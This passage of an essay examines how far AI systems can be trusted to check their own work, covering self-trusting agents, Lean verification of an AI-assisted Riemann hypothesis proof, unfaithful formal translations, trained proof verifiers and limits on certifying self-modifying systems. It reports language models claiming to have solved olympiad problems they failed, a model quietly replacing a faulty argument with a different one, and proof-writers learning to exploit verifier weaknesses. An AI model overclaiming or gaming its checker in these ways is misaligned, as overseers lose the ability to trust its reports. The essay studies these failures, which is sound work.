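The essay is right that people act on a confidence they cannot prove, and that one can build an agent to do the same. The fixed update mechanism does this. But it changes the agent's rule, so it solves the problem rather than showing there was none.

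The new rule also needs care, because too much trust can do harm. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) describes an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button. The agent may leave the task to its successor if it can prove that the button will be pressed. Suppose that every agent in the chain fully trusts the next one's proofs. Each can then reason that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone later will, so each leaves the task to the next and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses parametric polymorphism and has to ensure that the button is pressed within K steps avoids this problem, because its theory allows for K being 0, in which case waiting fails.

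### Does it matter in practice?

The reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a foundation then considering a grant to MIRI, mostly doubted that real systems would face the obstacle. One expected future agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helps. Another thought that a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use, and expected developers to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they are. Both accepted that the work would matter if people did prove strong claims about AI systems with a wide choice of actions.

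Soares agreed with much of this, including the prediction that principled probabilistic reasoning would not run into the same problem. He wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do. He disagreed that heuristics make the question irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either, and diagonal arguments are not limited to logic. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

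The reviewers' forecast was closer to what happened, since developers now train the leading AI systems and judge their reliability by testing. Soares's argument about heuristics is also weaker than it looks, because a heuristic might approximate probabilistic reasoning, which he agreed does not have this problem. But the obstacle applies as stated to a system that installs updates based on proofs, and its designers have to keep the checker unchanged, limit the number of generations, or add an assumption that the system cannot prove.

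## What does this suggest for AI systems that check their own work?

A simple, fixed checker can judge the work of a far more capable reasoner if the reasoner has to write out its proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good example. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from one known series.

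On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Besides the note, Alpöge released only Lean source code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

Claude had also written con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the proof. Two mathematicians, Sutherland and Rubinstein, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run some of the main checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude therefore helped write the proof, write one of the checkers and run some of the checks. Even so, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

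### Four questions about a Lean proof

Their statement follows a test that a blog for mathematicians learning Lean had published the week before. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends asking four questions before trusting Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
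4. Is the proof valid?

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In this statement, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib has to supply one. The statement therefore excludes s = 1.

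Compiling the code takes a powerful computer but little judgement. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and all obtained the same exported proof.

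The third question matters because a large body of code can redefine a name or symbol, making a familiar-looking theorem mean something else. The comparator tool guards against this. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, users give comparator a "challenge" file with the statement and a placeholder for the proof, a "solution" file, and a list of permitted axioms. Volunteers wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in that file. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files used by the proof were identical to the official ones, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

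For the fourth question, people ran several checkers on the full proof:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel (C++) | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda (Rust) | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Lean4Lean (Lean) | Accepted all files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche (Lean) | Newest version accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
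| con-ron (Rust) | Accepted by November 21 |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contains a kind of type definition that they did not support.

### What the confidence rests on

Claude helped write con-leche, which would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker. But people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and both accepted the proof. Even without con-leche, the proof has passed several checkers written in different programming languages, and a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of them.

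Con-leche also protects against a contradiction in Lean's logic itself, a problem the other checkers might share. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof that con-leche is consistent relative to set theory, and other programs can check this proof too. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs. One of the valid tests is called con-leche, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* shows that a separately written Rust checker accepted it in under three minutes.

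Con-leche's guarantee is only about consistency, and a consistent theory can prove false statements. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, consistency is enough, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it holds exactly when every positive whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × log H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence, so if Lean's logic is consistent and the proof follows its rules, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

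Readers don't have to trust Claude Code's report of the results either, because Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems encountered. The exported proof is data rather than a program, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with these checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, also written with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

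The checks do not explain why the proof works. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and by November 22 the draft was 265 pages long. The draft derives the hypothesis from a central inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a complete, readable account of the argument.

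### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A checker compares formal statements with formal proofs. It cannot determine what someone meant by a statement, so people have to read the statement to answer the first of the Xena Project's questions.

The blog gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts the definition of a false statement.

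In this case, people would notice the mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that produces a true but different statement is more dangerous. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed it did.

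Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for errors that leave a group off the theorem's list of all finite simple groups, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But a faulty definition that adds something extra to the list only weakens the theorem, which can still be proved.

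### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean code that often accompanies a written proof may not confirm the written argument, though readers may assume that it does.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression is 1 but the product is −1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the original argument was valid.

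The usual procedure encourages such replacements. An AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, but Lean doesn't check whether the proof still follows the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different argument to prove a different bound on the effect of pressure. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mistranslations in the lemma, it also reported the first discrepancy, in less than four minutes.

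They argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, though they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The argument doesn't affect the check of the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge released no written proof that could differ from the Lean code, but it does apply to any explanation that people write afterwards.

In an early reaction, *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, Villatoro (2026) was not surprised by the differences, having read the 166-page paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. Villatoro thinks people should validate the Lean code rather than the paper, and warns that a conceptual error in any of the code's more than 423,500 lines would invalidate the proof. This is too pessimistic, because the kernel checks every step. People only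 need to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. An error elsewhere might make a lemma different from what its author intended, but the final theorem would still follow.

### Can a translator always know when to stop?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always recognise when a faithful translation is impossible. Their example starts from an equation between whole numbers, such as

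x + y − n = 0.

An author defines N as the smallest n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers x and y, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but N does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives N = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts the proof that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the author's r does not exist.

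To recognise such cases in general, a translator would have to determine, for any equation of this kind, whether it lacks a solution for some n. This is at least as hard as determining whether a program halts on every input. For any program, a theorem about whole-number equations lets us write an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The equation therefore lacks a solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can always determine whether this happens, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. Similar definitions lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

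The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that faithful translation is impossible for ordinary mathematics. A translator doesn't have to determine whether N exists. It can add "suppose that such an n exists" to the Lean statement, or leave the existence of N as a separate claim for someone to prove. Human mathematicians can't answer all these questions either. The examples from real projects are better evidence of a practical problem.

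### Checking without a formal checker

No kernel can check whether a translation is faithful, so developers often leave that judgment to an AI. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to stop only when its Lean statement compiles and has the same meaning as the original. Lean can check that the statement compiles, but the model has to judge for itself whether the meaning is the same.

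Meta tried something similar on a large scale in spring 2026, when it announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the work of checking whether the translations were faithful. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through these and found none that were accurate, although all the code had compiled. These reviews were informal and covered only parts of the collection, but they show that agreement between AI systems can be a poor substitute for an expert reader.

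Language models have also had trouble judging proofs in ordinary language. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had human experts grade the solutions. The models first tested all scored below 5%, yet regularly claimed to have solved the problems. When two of the models graded the same solutions, they gave up to 20 times as many points as the experts had.

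Training can improve this considerably. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained one model, the verifier, to grade proofs and another to write them. The verifier learned from expert scores on proofs for about 17,500 contest problems. A proof received 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

Training the verifier on scores alone was not enough, because it could give a bad proof the right score while pointing to errors that were not there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real, and used its judgements to train the verifier further. The average quality score this model gave the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

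They also found that when the proof-writing model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. They then based about a quarter of the reward on the accuracy of the self-assessment, so a model could score higher by reporting an error than by calling a flawed proof correct. With many rounds of revision and 64 separate checks of each promising proof, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

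This shows that self-checking without a formal checker can be very useful. But passing all 64 checks is weaker evidence than passing 64 independent ones, because one model produced them all and may make the same mistake every time. The proof-writing model also learns to satisfy the verifier, so it may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Shao and colleagues had to keep training the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge so that it could keep up with the proof-writing model. A Lean kernel can have bugs too, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but people can find and fix them in the code. They can also prove that a kernel like con-leche has no bugs that would let a contradiction through, and nobody has a comparable proof for a trained verifier.

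### Must a trusted system be less capable?

Some recent theorems seem to set a limit on how capable a reliable AI can be. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** whenever the system gives an answer, the answer is correct. It may always say "don't know" instead.
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
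- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Suppose a system A examines programs and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes a program P and a record R of a run of A:

1. If R is a genuine record of A examining P and answering "always halts", G runs P on the input (P, R) and returns something different from P's answer.
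2. Otherwise, G halts at once.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only after A has correctly found that P always halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof, but an accurate A never answers "always halts" for G. Suppose it did, and let R be the record of that run. On the input (G, R), G would have to return something different from its own answer. This is impossible, so G would never finish, and A's answer would be wrong.

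The person succeeds by making an extra assumption, not by reasoning better. Like the person, A may be able to prove that if A is accurate, then G always halts. The person then assumes that A is accurate, and if that assumption is false, the conclusion may be false too. A cannot safely make the same assumption, for much the same reason that, by Löb's theorem, a theory cannot prove its own reflection principles. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. One could write a similar program about a particular person's judgements.

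The limit remains even if A is restricted to finite problems. For any number of steps t, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within t steps if A is accurate. People who trust A can give a short proof of this, but A must output "don't know" unless it runs for almost t steps. Panigrahy and Sharan also show that a system whose answers are only approximately calibrated must decline to judge some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%.

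The definition of accuracy allows a system to decline to answer, so A remains accurate when it answers "don't know" about G. However, A does not qualify as "human-level reasoning", because that definition excludes any system that misses even one problem a person can solve. A system could fail this test and still prove every theorem that mathematicians care about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system may solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that developers can build a new version that handles G, although there will then be a new G for that version.

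Proof checkers already work this way. The version of con-leche that came with Lean declined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a newer version accepted it. Of the 247 tests with an expected answer, Kiota gave that answer in 242 and declined the other five, including OpenAI's proofs about fluids. Declining a good proof makes a checker less useful, but not less trustworthy. The theorem does not measure how often useful problems would be affected.

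### Can anyone certify a system that keeps changing?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the stronger claim that a system can be certified to remain safe only if it has stopped changing and is therefore no longer general.

The argument begins with Rice's theorem, from 1953. For any property of what programs compute, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method of verification can have all three of these features:

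- **Soundness:** it certifies only safe systems.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every safe system.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in a reasonable time.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one can always check a single finite system in principle, although this may take far too long. No algorithm can check all possible finite systems together.

These results allow a method that is sound and tractable but sometimes declines to give an answer. The Linux verifier for eBPF programs is designed to be one. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. CakeML's developers, for example, proved their compiler correct.

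Gumbau Mezquita describes the update rule of a self-modifying system as a function that turns each program into its successor. Suppose the rule depends only on what a program computes, that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe both before and after an update. Whether the update preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe then also depends only on what the program computes. The update preserves this status for some programs and not for others, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine for every program whether its status is preserved.

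This part of the argument is correct, but it does not follow that a system must stop changing before anyone can certify it. A small example shows why. Call a program safe if it returns an even number for every input, and use this update rule:

- If the program returns 2 for the input 0, add 1 to all its answers.
- Otherwise, add 4 to all its answers.

The rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. For example, it turns the safe program that always returns 2 into the unsafe program that always returns 3. If the system starts with the program that always returns 0, its successors are the programs that always return 4, 8, 12 and so on. The system never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that it remains safe forever, because its answers are always multiples of 4. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every starting program, but it doesn't rule out a proof for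 this one.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor able to judge a general system would have to be general too, and would then need its own supervisor. This would follow if the supervisor had to work out by itself whether the system is safe, but it can instead require the system to supply a proof. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. Con-leche, for example, can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to find one. If developers can state formally what "safe" means, a fixed checker could decide which updates to allow, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system. But it would also block any safe update that nobody had proved safe.
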